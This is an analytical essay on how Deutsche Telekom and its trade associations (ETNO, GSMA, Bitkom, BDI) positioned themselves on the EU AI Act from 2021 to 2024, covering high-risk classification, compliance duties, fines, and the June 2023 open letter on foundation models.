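# Deutsche Telekom's positions on the EU AI Act during its negotiation, 2021 to 2024

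## The AI Act, Deutsche Telekom's interest in it and the surviving record

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Depending on the risk a use of AI poses, the law bans it, allows it under strict conditions or, in most cases, leaves it largely free of new rules. The European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Deutsche Telekom is a German telecommunications group that uses AI, sells it to other companies and lobbies in Brussels. Few statements about the law that it published under its own name during the negotiation have come to light. Most of the evidence about its position comes from trade associations it belongs to and from an open letter that its chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, signed in June 2023.

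### The proposal and its path into law

The Commission's text began with a short list of banned practices. It banned systems that harm people by manipulating them without their awareness, systems that exploit a group's age or disability, and social scoring by public authorities. With exceptions, it also barred the police from using live biometric systems, such as face recognition, to identify people in public places.

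The next class, high-risk systems, takes up most of the text. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a machine or a medical device, or because its purpose was listed in Annex III, which covered areas including recruitment, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Under critical infrastructure, the 2021 text named road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It did not name telecom networks, but the final Act adds "critical digital infrastructure" to the same entry. Before a high-risk system could go on sale, it needed risk management, checks on its training data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and an assessment of whether it met the rules.

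Transparency duties applied more widely and were less demanding. Chatbot providers had to tell people they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious, and anyone publishing a deepfake had to label it.

The 2021 proposal divided these duties between providers and deployers, a distinction that matters a great deal for a telecom operator. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, which the proposal called a "user", uses the system. Providers of high-risk systems bore nearly all the duties. Deployers had to follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs and report serious incidents. A company that put its own brand on somebody else's high-risk system, or substantially modified it, became a provider. For the gravest breaches, the proposal allowed fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual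 turnover.

The Council, in which the member governments sit, settled its version of the law in December 2022, and Parliament voted on its own on 14 June 2023. Bitkom's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records that the trilogue, the three-way negotiation that fixes the final text, began the same month. Bitkom is the German digital industry association, and Deutsche Telekom is a member. The negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023. During the process, lawmakers added a subject that the 2021 text had not singled out, large models that can serve many tasks. Parliament called these foundation models, and the final Act calls them general-purpose AI models. The Commission has since proposed changes to the law in its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, which Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses.

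### What Deutsche Telekom had at stake

Deutsche Telekom's fullest account of its AI business is an undated web page, *Shape, take responsibility, act*. It describes chatbots in customer service, software that helps specialists plan the fibre network, and tools that recognise patterns in attempted cyberattacks. According to the page, business customers use more than 200 of the company's AI solutions. The page cites a staff training figure from September 2024, so it is a poor guide to the business in 2021. The company was already using AI with its own customers and supplying it to others in 2018, three years before the AI Act was proposed. Its brochure from that year, *Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI*, mentions a chatbot called Tinka that served customers in Austria, and work by its IT services arm, T-Systems, to help the German railway predict whether trains would run on time.

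A rough comparison of these uses with the 2021 text suggests that the bans probably mattered least. After the Act entered into force, the company reviewed its AI applications across the EU and found no sign of a prohibited one, according to Deutsche Telekom's *The EU AI Act at Telekom*. This is the company's own assessment, but it is consistent with the uses listed above. Chatbots fell under the transparency duty, which is easy to meet. The treatment of network software was less certain because it depended on how the legislators would define critical infrastructure and what they would count as a safety component. Sales to business customers carried the largest potential burden. If Deutsche Telekom sold a customer its own system for screening job applicants, for example, it would have to meet the full set of provider duties for that system.

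Large language models are a different case, because Deutsche Telekom says on its AI page that it will not develop them on its own and relies on partnerships instead. That leaves room for joint development, and the company also founded the Global Telco AI Alliance, whose stated goal involves "innovative AI models", with the operators e&, Singtel and SK Telecom. Still, the company mostly builds on models that others have trained. It gains if the law obliges the developers of those models to test and document them, because it needs that information to meet its own duties, but it loses if the same obligations make the models more expensive or keep them out of Europe. So we cannot infer from its commercial interest alone which rules for foundation models it would have wanted.

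Deutsche Telekom also had its own AI rules before the negotiation began. Its nine guidelines from 2018 commit it, among other things, to naming who is responsible for each AI system, telling customers when they are dealing with an AI, and keeping a "kill switch" so that it can stop a system at any time. Deutsche Telekom says on its digital ethics page that the guidelines now have the same rank as its Code of Conduct and are part of its code for suppliers. Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies*, an outside assessment from 2020, found no commitment in them to respect human rights when developing and using algorithms.

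These promises overlap with parts of the proposal, which also required disclosure of chatbots and a means of interrupting high-risk systems. They do not show that Deutsche Telekom supported the Act, since a company can follow a rule voluntarily and still oppose a law that makes it enforceable. Voluntary guidelines have often been used to argue that no law is needed.

### What the company and its associations said before April 2021

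The debate over an AI law started more than a year before the proposal. On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which set out policy options, and asked for comments by 14 June. It received more than 1,200 replies to an online questionnaire, as well as written submissions. Industry's general position is well documented. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), a study of the views of companies, trade unions and campaign groups in the consultation, found that business respondents tended to want fewer mandatory requirements and more self-regulation than other respondents did.

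Bitkom reacted on the day of publication. Its president, Achim Berg, said that the Commission had the right objectives but lacked the measures to reach them (Bitkom, 2020). The association followed up with detailed comments on 12 June.

ETNO's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is the more telling document for a telecom operator. It is the June 2020 reply to the White Paper from the association of European telecom operators, now called Connect Europe. ETNO backed rules graded by risk, including a check on high-risk applications before they enter the market, and found it "very sensible" that the White Paper would treat an application as high-risk only if both the sector and the use were risky. It thought the definition of AI was far too broad because it could cover almost any software. ETNO also called biometric identification in public places highly problematic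 and wanted it always classed as high-risk if the law allowed it at all.

ETNO's main concern was who in the value chain should be responsible for an AI system. It invoked the "polluter pays principle", which in environmental law makes whoever causes the damage bear its cost. For AI, ETNO argued, this means that duties should fall on those best placed to reduce the risk, and it named hardware manufacturers and software developers. If the EU tightened its liability rules, it said, the last link in the chain, "such as the deployer or trader", must not be left to bear the liability alone, because a deployer can meet its own obligations only if the companies further up have met theirs. Similarly, if checks on training data became mandatory, ETNO wanted dataset suppliers to certify that their data met EU standards.

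ETNO gave the example of a hospital buying a connection that uses AI to guarantee the quality of service. Because healthcare is a risky sector, the operator selling the connection might be supplying a high-risk system, even though the same software sold to an office would not be high-risk. ETNO proposed counting only risks that the system itself poses directly. Otherwise, it warned, a component's legal class could change depending on where it was installed.

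Another of ETNO's examples raises a difficulty for this position that ETNO did not resolve. A research institution develops a system, a company builds it into a service and a public agency uses it for something dangerous. ETNO pointed out that the first two may not know during development where the system will end up. That is a fair point, but it counts against placing responsibility on developers, because if the danger comes from the use, the party that chooses the use is often best placed to prevent it. The 2021 proposal dealt with this by tying a provider's duties to the purpose for which it intended the system, and by treating a deployer that changed the purpose of a high-risk system as a provider. Most of the duties fell on providers, which is roughly what ETNO had asked for, although there is no evidence that its reply was the cause. ETNO returned to the subject with GSMA, the worldwide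 association of mobile operators, in the *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

Germany took over the presidency of the Council on 1 July 2020, two weeks after the consultation on the White Paper had ended. Deutsche Telekom set out what it wanted from the presidency in its own paper, *Positionen der Deutschen Telekom zur EU-Ratspräsidentschaft Deutschlands* (2020). The paper covers 5G, cloud computing, merger control, platform regulation and many other subjects, but mentions AI only in passing. The company says that a marketplace for cloud services would help companies to advance AI projects, that data marketplaces can offer AI tools for analysis, and that public authorities make too little use of AI systems. The paper contains nothing about the White Paper or about rules for AI.

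Two passages nevertheless make arguments similar to those in ETNO's reply. In the section on ePrivacy, the special EU rules for communications data, Deutsche Telekom argued that AI in European industry depends on large amounts of data and that operators should be free to process such data in pseudonymised form. ETNO had complained that stricter privacy rules for telecoms undercut the use of personal data for training AI. The other passage concerns the EU directive on network security, which at the time left out the makers of hardware and software. Deutsche Telekom wanted security obligations and liability rules extended to them, arguing that the directive did not cover the whole digital value chain. This is ETNO's argument about AI applied to cybersecurity, and Deutsche Telekom made it in its own name. The company therefore probably agreed with ETNO about where responsibility for AI should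 lie, but this is an inference from its position on cybersecurity.

It is still unclear whether Deutsche Telekom also sent the Commission a reply of its own. Web searches found none for the 2020 White Paper consultation or the feedback round that followed the proposal in 2021. But the most likely sources, the Commission's downloadable file of all 2020 contributions and the list of 2021 contributions on its "Have your say" portal, have not been checked. Neither has the German lobby register, though it started only in 2022, after both rounds had closed. The company may have replied only through associations. In its 2020 corporate responsibility report, it said that it contributes to legislation through position papers and consultation replies within associations, such as ETNO. That remark was about EU rules on sustainable investment, so it describes a general practice but does not prove what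 the company did on AI.

### How much each kind of evidence can prove

The best evidence of what Deutsche Telekom wanted from the AI Act would be its own statements on that question from the time of the negotiation, but few of its statements fit that description. The pages on which it now describes its compliance with the Act, or its decision to join the Commission's voluntary AI Pact on 25 September 2024, show how it treats a law already in force. They are not reliable evidence of what it wanted while the text was still being negotiated.

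Deutsche Telekom's annual reports are more useful, because they list the topics of its political advocacy each year. AI is not among the 13 topics for 2021 (*Political advocacy*), the 12 for 2022 (*Political advocacy tools*) or the 13 for 2023. It first appears among the nine topics for 2024. This suggests that AI was not a priority for the company during most of the negotiation. The company may still have lobbied on the Act, since the lists are short summaries and headings such as "data economy" could include some of that work. The EU's Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare which laws they target, is a better source for checking this.

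The chief executive's signature proves that Höttges was willing to put his name to the letter. TelecomTV's *DT and Orange join protest against Europe's planned AI rules* overstated this by reporting that the operators themselves had signed. Krempl and Hahn's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm* more accurately attributed the letter to more than 150 managers of companies such as Deutsche Telekom, since the list of signatories gives Höttges by name, with his post beside it. A chief executive does not sign such a letter as a private citizen, so it is fair to treat his signature as a sign of the company's general direction. It is much weaker evidence of the company's position on details, because a text that suits so many signatories has to be broad. Signing it does not mean that Höttges would have chosen every phrase or that his company had worked out a policy behind it.

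Association fees make up most of Deutsche Telekom's spending on political advocacy, and in 2023 it paid 474,995 euros to the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and 376,833 euros to Bitkom. But an association's position only proves what the association decided to publish. Members bargain over a joint paper, and a member that loses an argument usually stays silent about it. How closely the paper reflects one company's views also depends on the other members. ETNO's members are operators with similar businesses, so its views on deployers are probably close to Deutsche Telekom's. Bitkom also represents software companies, to which ETNO wanted to shift responsibility, so its papers are a poor guide to an operator's views on that question.

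## Risk classification and compliance duties: the telecom associations' 2021 paper

Deutsche Telekom's closest link to the detailed debate about the Commission's proposal is a six-page joint paper by ETNO and GSMA. The paper is undated but went online in November 2021, seven months after the proposal, and it names no member company.

The two associations welcomed the proposal's risk-based approach and its focus on uses of AI instead of the technology itself. They also agreed that providers should have more duties than deployers, because often only the provider knows whether a system needs an update and can supply it. This matches what ETNO had written about responsibility in 2020. Their criticism was about which systems would count as high-risk and how much work the law would require for those systems.

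### The definition of AI and the high-risk list

The proposal classed software as an AI system if its developers had used any method listed in Annex I and it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list covered machine learning, but also statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation, a way of updating probabilities as new data arrive. ETNO and GSMA objected that ordinary data processing also uses these methods, so the definition could cover all software. If the list had to mention them, the associations wanted the methods to count only where a system uses them to extract decisions from data automatically. Bitkom (2021) went further in its own paper of 4 August and asked for "statistical approaches" to be deleted.

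The objection is fair as a matter of drafting, but the broad definition mattered less than the objection suggests, because falling under it did not make a program high-risk. A statistical sales forecast would have counted as AI and still faced almost no duties. The breadth mattered mainly where simple software did a job listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants. There it is easy to defend, because rejection harms an applicant just as much when the software is simple.

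The final Act has no list of techniques. Its definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* reproduces, covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* confirms that not every software application falls within it. The law moved in the direction the associations wanted, but its wording closely follows the OECD's definition, and many other organisations had made the same complaint.

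On classification, ETNO and GSMA wanted a finer filter. Under the proposal, every system intended for a use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. The text did contain criteria for judging harm, but the Commission was to apply them only when adding new uses to the list. The associations wanted context, purpose and likely harm to decide the class of each system within a listed area as well. They suggested three tests:

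- **Decision:** what the system decides, and whether the outcome can affect safety or fundamental rights.
- **Method:** how the system works, since self-learning systems could pose a greater risk than predictive statistics.
- **Transparency:** how easily people can monitor and control the system, since an opaque one is riskier.

ETNO praised the White Paper's combined test of sector and use in 2020, but in 2021 ETNO and GSMA welcomed the more targeted list that replaced it. Bitkom, in its own 2021 paper, wanted the combined test restored. Deutsche Telekom belongs to all three associations, so if it had a settled view on this point, at least one of the two 2021 papers differed from it.

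Elsewhere the two papers share whole phrases. Both warn about "the sum and overlap of requirements" and call for "clear and easy-to-handle requirements". Somebody probably carried text from one association to the other. It could have been Deutsche Telekom, any other operator with a German business, or the associations' own staff.

### Two recruitment chatbots

ETNO and GSMA used the example of two chatbots in a human resources department, one that only gives information to potential applicants and one that makes recruitment decisions on its own. They argued that the law had to treat the two differently and that the proposal's "static approach" made this impossible.

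The decision bot was clearly high-risk under the 2021 text, because Annex III covered systems intended for recruitment or selection, "notably for advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications" (quoted in Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, 2021). The information bot is a harder case. If it only explains how to upload a CV, it is arguably not a recruitment system, but if it also tells visitors which jobs are open, it comes close to advertising vacancies. Once a system fell under a listed use, its provider could not avoid the high-risk classification by showing that the system was harmless. The associations assumed that the proposal covered the information bot, which is not certain, but the gap they described was real.

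Of the associations' three tests, only the decision test reliably separates the two bots, because the information bot decides nothing about anybody. The other two can rank the information bot as riskier, even though the decision bot is the one that turns people away. Suppose the information bot runs on a large language model, while the decision bot applies a fixed formula to grades and years of experience. The information bot is then riskier under the method test, because it uses machine learning, and under the transparency test, because anyone can inspect the decision bot's formula. ETNO and GSMA gave no rule for weighing the tests against each other, so adopting them as they stood would have created some of the legal uncertainty the associations complained about.

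The final Act solves the problem differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, which gives the text of that article, a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This exemption, in Article 6(3), applies if the system is intended to do one of four things:

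- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The information bot would probably not be classified as high-risk. The final Annex III covers placing "targeted job advertisements", which is narrower than advertising vacancies. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a system falls under the recruitment entry only if it relates to the substance of the recruitment process. The draft exempts tools that schedule interviews or send applicants a personalised acknowledgement, treating both as narrow procedural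 tasks. A bot that gives every visitor the same answers resembles these tools. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the bot goes on the market and register the bot in an EU database.

In their 2021 paper, ETNO and GSMA contrasted bots that inform job applicants with bots that decide on them autonomously. The Act treats the second kind as high-risk, along with much software that makes no decisions on its own. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even where recruiters can overrule it, and a provider cannot avoid that classification by adding a human to the process.

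Even if it would otherwise qualify for the exemption, a system in an Annex III area is always high-risk if it profiles people, which in data protection law means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their performance, interests or reliability. Suppose the employer upgrades its information bot to read a visitor's CV and suggest suitable vacancies. Although the bot still only provides information, it would very likely be high-risk because it now evaluates the visitor and influences which jobs that person hears about. The draft guidelines treat a similar tool differently when the candidate runs it and nobody else sees the results, because the employer then has no control over it.

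The associations wanted an exemption based on an open assessment of harm. The final Act has an exemption, but the Commission reads its four conditions as a closed list and wants them interpreted narrowly. The exemption is not evidence that the associations' paper had any effect. The Council's 2022 version and Parliament's 2023 version each had their own filter, and the final one was negotiated in the trilogue.

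There was also a case for keeping the fixed list. A commentary on the labour-law blog Global Workplace Law & Policy described classing AI used at work as high-risk as appropriate, and argued that the proposal was still far from protecting workers adequately. Job applicants rarely know how software has handled their application, so they cannot challenge it. The supplier knows, but has a commercial interest in a low risk class. A fixed list decides the risk class before that interest can influence it. The European Commission's draft guidelines give a related justification, citing the imbalance of power between recruiters and candidates and how much employers know about applicants. Article 6(3) removes part of this protection, because the provider judges its own system and no authority has to agree before the sale. The drawback of a fixed list is that some harmless tools carry the full set of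 duties.

### Documentation, data, retraining and fines

For systems that remained high-risk, ETNO and GSMA called the duties potentially costly and excessive, and predicted "chilling effects" on the use of AI. They did not estimate the cost, and some of their objections were stronger than others.

The associations complained about having to keep technical documentation for "over 10 years, including pictures". The proposal required them to keep it for ten years from the day the system went on the market, and required photographs only where the AI was part of a physical product. The final Act keeps the ten-year period (*Article 18*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

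The associations' objection to the data rules was much better. The proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "free of errors and complete", and the associations replied that nobody can guarantee that data is free of errors or say when it is complete. Taken literally, the requirement would have excluded almost any large dataset. The final text, as quoted in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025), requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's intended purpose.

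ETNO and GSMA asked for stricter rules in some areas. They wanted developers to document all data processing and identify the source of any pre-trained model they had used. They also wanted the security rules to cover attacks that reveal training data, and the final Act mentions attacks on confidentiality. These requests suit operators that build on other companies' models.

The associations also feared that routine retraining would count as a "substantial modification", after which a high-risk system needs a new assessment. They wanted a reassessment only where a change makes the system riskier. The proposal already partly addressed this by exempting changes to a learning system that the provider had planned and documented at the first assessment. The final Act includes this idea in its definition of a substantial modification. It rightly does not exempt every change meant as an improvement,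 since retraining can raise a system's average accuracy while making it worse for a particular group of people.

The associations also worried about arbitrary requests from authorities and about trade secrets. They wanted authorities to demand proof of compliance only when there were grounds for concern. The final Act requires the authority to give reasons for its request, which is a weaker condition.

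On fines, ETNO and GSMA wrote only that they were high and that the high-risk class therefore needed very clear boundaries. Maike Scholz, who leads Deutsche Telekom's digital ethics squad, put 1 percent of group revenue at 1.12 billion euros in *Von Hashtags zu Handlungen* (2024), a set of slides on implementing the Act. The proposal allowed fines of up to 6 percent of revenue for breaking the data rules and 4 percent for breaking most other duties. The final Act raised the ceiling for banned practices to 7 percent but lowered it to 3 percent for the duties on high-risk systems. On 2023 revenue, Deutsche Telekom's maximum fine for breaking the data rules thus fell from about 6.7 to 3.4 billion euros. Actual fines depend on the gravity of the breach and could be far smaller.

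### Existing processes, sandboxes and guidance

Because AI and data protection are closely linked, ETNO and GSMA proposed extending the risk management that companies already run under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, instead of creating a second system for AI. At a minimum, they wanted the requirements of the different laws to match.

The final Act creates separate requirements but lets companies meet some of them through existing processes. Providers that already manage risks under other EU laws can add AI risks to those processes. Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. They can reuse parts of their data protection assessment, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since made this easier. This is little help to a telecom operator using recruitment software, because the duty to assess fundamental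 rights falls mainly on public bodies and on companies that provide public services, credit or insurance.

The proposal set rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision, but let each country decide whether to have one. ETNO and GSMA wanted to make sandboxes mandatory, and the 2024 Act did so by requiring every member state to ensure that at least one exists.

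ETNO and GSMA asked for guidelines three years before the AI Act entered into force, which was hardly realistic because legislators were still writing the law. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on the high-risk classification, six months before the duties were due to apply. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft in May.

Technical standards were also late. They matter because a company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. ETNO and GSMA asked for a timetable for the standards and a transition period until they were available. Bitkom wanted the Commission to order the standards before the Act was published. The Commission did so in May 2023, but the standards were still not ready when companies needed them.

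### Deutsche Telekom's preparations and the postponement of 2026

Deutsche Telekom's own preparations resemble the associations' proposal to build on existing systems. Scholz described the approach as "Use what you have", meaning that the company would use its existing processes as far as possible and extend them where necessary. The slides list an internal privacy requirement for AI that combines the GDPR, the AI Act and the group's binding corporate rules on privacy. They also give a timetable: compliance with the bans by the end of 2024, group-wide implementation of the Act by July 2025 and a single software tool for AI governance by mid-2026. One would expect a large company to organise compliance with a new law this way, whatever it had wanted from the legislators.

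All technology that Deutsche Telekom uses or sells already goes through an internal security and privacy check, which has included an ethics assessment for AI since 2020. In an earlier version of its page on the Act, the company called this check the Privacy and Security Assessment. In the current version, it uses the name Digital Trust Assessment and says it is gradually building the classification of AI systems into the check. Under the AI Pact, the company has also committed to identifying its high-risk systems.

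Deutsche Telekom has not published how many high-risk AI systems it has or what compliance costs, so its account can't be used to check the burden the associations predicted. It probably does have some high-risk systems. A slide in Scholz's overview of AI at the company includes the name Eightfold, an American firm whose software matches people with jobs. The slide gives no further detail, but if Deutsche Telekom uses the software to rank applicants, it is the deployer of a high-risk system of the kind the associations wrote about.

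The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. The legislators acknowledged that the compliance burden had turned out "heavier than expected". They blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures.

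ETNO and GSMA correctly warned about both in 2021. Their broader prediction, that the duties themselves would discourage companies from using AI, remains untested. The first test will be only partial, because a provider that has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the new date can keep selling it without meeting the duties as long as the design stays the same.

The 2026 regulation also clarifies the position of network software. ETNO and GSMA had listed network planning, predictive maintenance and energy saving among their members' uses of AI, but they did not raise the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III. Under the amended Act, software that only optimises performance or makes a service more efficient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Tools for planning a fibre network should therefore stay outside the high-risk class, but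 software that could cut off emergency calls if it failed might fall within it.

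## Foundation models: the open letter of June 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal addressed foundation models only in a recital, which said that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with the companies that built on them. Members of Parliament added an article on such models to their own version. They passed that text on 14 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT became public, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. On 30 June, Höttges and more than 150 others, most of them company heads, asked the legislators to revise the text.

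### What Parliament wanted from model providers

The new article, 28b, set out duties for whoever provides a foundation model. Bitkom listed them in its paper of 13 July 2023 on the trilogue. A provider had to:

- analyse, monitor and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- manage its training data so as to limit bias;
- evaluate the model throughout its life, for example for predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
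- measure and reduce the energy and resources it consumes;
- write technical documentation, keep it for ten years, and give instructions to companies that build on the model;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, also had to disclose that the content came from a machine, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. All of this applied to open-source models too.

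The law firm Sidley explains in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that Article 28b did not cover companies that merely use a foundation model. But a company that commissioned a model could count as its provider. The industry federation BDI, in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), quotes a passage extending the generative duties to providers that "specialize a foundation model into a generative AI system". Deutsche Telekom would therefore have had no duties under Article 28b for using another firm's finished chatbot, but it might have had to meet the generative duties if it turned a general model into its own chatbot.

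Parliament did not place foundation models in the high-risk class. Krempl and Hahn note, citing a TIME investigation, that OpenAI had lobbied for this outcome. Still, several of the duties Parliament set for these models resembled those for high-risk systems, and they applied whether a customer used a model to sort job applications or to write birthday cards.

### What the signatories asked for

The signatories' main objection was that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases", in the English wording given by Shin (2023) in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*. Two of Deutsche Telekom's associations, ETNO and GSMA, had already argued in 2021 that the law should regulate AI according to its use, so Höttges endorsed a principle they shared when he signed the letter. The signatories added that companies developing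 and implementing such models would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. Innovative companies would then probably move activities abroad, they wrote, investors would withdraw their capital, and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity.

The signatories wanted the law to state only broad principles, within a risk-based approach. A specialised EU body of experts would apply the principles and keep adapting the details as the technology and its risks became clearer. They wanted legislators to develop this procedure in dialogue with business. They also called for a transatlantic framework, which they considered necessary for credible safeguards and fair competition.

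The signatories called the need for regulation undeniable and asked for a revised law, which the English version, *Open Letter EU AI Act*, describes as "proportionate, forward looking legislation". The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, says that transparency in model development, labelling of AI-generated content and safety tests before release must of course be examined, which is weaker than agreeing to make them compulsory. Krempl and Hahn report that the signatories thought self-regulation sufficient for these things, but the German text does not say so, and the letter's call for a dedicated regulator suggests otherwise.

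The proposal's main weakness is that the signatories drafted no principles, so nobody could tell whether the expert body would impose lighter duties than Parliament or much the same ones. The body could correct mistakes faster than a legislature, an advantage when the technology changes every few months. But companies would learn their obligations later and have less assurance that these would last. Business groups, including ETNO and GSMA, had already been complaining about legal uncertainty for two years.

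Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, replied that "the aggressive lobby of a few" was hijacking other serious companies. He said the draft provided for standards developed by industry and a light regime that required transparency and "nothing else" (both remarks appear in Krempl and Hahn's report). But besides documentation and disclosure, the draft included duties that went beyond transparency, such as reducing risks to democracy, cutting energy use and preventing illegal output.

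### The predicted exodus

The signatories gave no evidence that companies or capital would leave. The letter contains no cost estimate, survey of investors or example of a company planning to move. The signatories also overlooked that moving abroad would not have freed a company from the Act unless it also gave up its European customers. The Act applies to anyone who puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

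The prediction is more plausible if limited to small developers, because the fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on them than on large ones. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, told Shin that companies like Google had "an armada of lawyers", whereas start-ups might hesitate to develop AI, or to do so in Europe. This could well have worried the three founders of the French model developer Mistral, all of whom signed. It is a less obvious concern for Deutsche Telekom, which has a large legal department.

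Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens and a signatory of the letter, said in April 2026 that most of his company's 1 billion euros for industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026). His statement gives the prediction some support, but he was campaigning for changes to the law, and his complaint concerned industrial AI and the Data Act, not duties on foundation models. Deutsche Telekom had opened a data centre for industrial AI in Munich that February, with Siemens among its partners. Neither case is strong evidence of how the rules on models affected investment overall.

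The signatories also claimed that countries with the most powerful language models would have a decisive competitive advantage. In *How Europe can make the most of AI*, published by the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, Meyers and Springford (2023) argued instead that productivity gains come from the spread of AI through the economy, and that policymakers should therefore focus on getting businesses to adopt it. On that view, Europe can gain a great deal from models trained elsewhere, as long as their developers offer them in Europe. The argument also fits Deutsche Telekom's strategy of not building large models alone.

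### What a company that adapts models needs

Whether lighter duties on model developers would help a company that builds on their models depends on which duties are removed. If Deutsche Telekom built a tool for ranking job applicants on another firm's language model and sold it, it would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to explain how the system works, what data went into it and where it fails. It could test the finished tool itself, but it could not reconstruct the training data. If the model's developer refused to help, Deutsche Telekom would have to drop the product or take a legal risk.

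Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the ethics of AI, made a similar point in reply to the letter. She told Shin that without the rules "the full weight of compliance requirements would also fall on developers and deployers", which was more likely to stifle innovation.

According to Bitkom's account, another article in Parliament's text also required suppliers of components for high-risk systems to give the system's provider what it needed to comply, including information. Without Article 28b, the recruitment tool would therefore still have had some protection. Deleting the article would have mattered more for a customer service chatbot, which is not normally high-risk, because Deutsche Telekom would have depended on its contract with the model's developer.

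A large operator can negotiate such a contract, but perhaps not on equal terms with the biggest American developers. Parliament wanted to protect small companies and start-ups from unfair terms imposed by a stronger party. BDI asked to extend this protection to larger companies that had tried to negotiate and failed. It also asked that companies using third-party software under their own brand not inherit the provider's responsibilities. Both requests would have suited Deutsche Telekom, although there is no sign that they came from it.

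The duties on energy use or democracy would have given Deutsche Telekom little that it needed for its own compliance, so it had reason to prefer a narrower article. The letter does not distinguish these duties from those that would have supplied the company with information.

### The associations during the trilogue

The industry association Bitkom opposed special rules for foundation models in principle but proposed a reduced set of duties as a fallback. It wanted to delete the duties to monitor risks, mitigate bias, evaluate the model, save resources and prevent illegal content, along with the copyright summary. It would keep the duties on documentation, instructions and quality management, with protection for trade secrets, and require developers to give deployers reasonable support. Bitkom reasoned that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general model, and that a deployer often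 lacks the data to meet its duties alone. It cited the open letter and described the more than 150 signatories as "European users of AI", although they included Mistral's founders and Meta's chief AI scientist.

In October, Bitkom and its French counterpart, Numeum, wrote to the negotiators. In *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotiations* (2023), they said it was "far too early" for specific rules on foundation models. They asked the legislators to focus any such rules on the exchange of information along the value chain.

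BDI took a similar position on 19 September. It rejected Article 28b as drafted, wanted developers to be responsible only for known, concrete risks, and argued that governments, not companies, should define risks to democracy. But it also warned against a "monopolization" of information that would keep other companies from meeting their duties for high-risk systems, and it supported limited duties to provide information, for instance on explainability. These last two positions are closer to the interests of a company that adapts models than anything in the open letter.

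By the autumn, the negotiators were discussing two tiers of rules, with stricter duties for the most capable models. The talks broke down on 9 November at a Council working group meeting. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) recounts that Germany, France and Italy turned against regulating foundation models, under pressure from national AI companies, and that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, according to the Euractiv report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*.

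On 17 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that BDI and MEDEF, the French employers' federation, had backed resistance to the two tiers in a joint letter to the negotiators. MEDEF's president had signed the open letter in June.

On 23 November, 33 industry representatives published a joint statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). Bitkom signed it through its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, but BDI, ETNO and GSMA did not sign. The statement supports limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency and rejects a separate category of "high-impact" models, arguing that nobody can measure high impact. The cost it cites, more than 300,000 euros for a company with 50 employees, is for putting one AI-enabled product on the market, not for training a foundation model.

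A day later, the European Round Table for Industry (ERT), a forum of about 60 chief executives and chairs, wrote to the Commission. ERT (2023) opposed stricter duties on foundation models and repeated the warning that companies might relocate, but it also wanted the law to require model providers to share information on data, parameters and evaluation tests with downstream companies. ERT (2026) lists Höttges as a member, but this does not establish that he was a member in 2023 or contributed to the letter.

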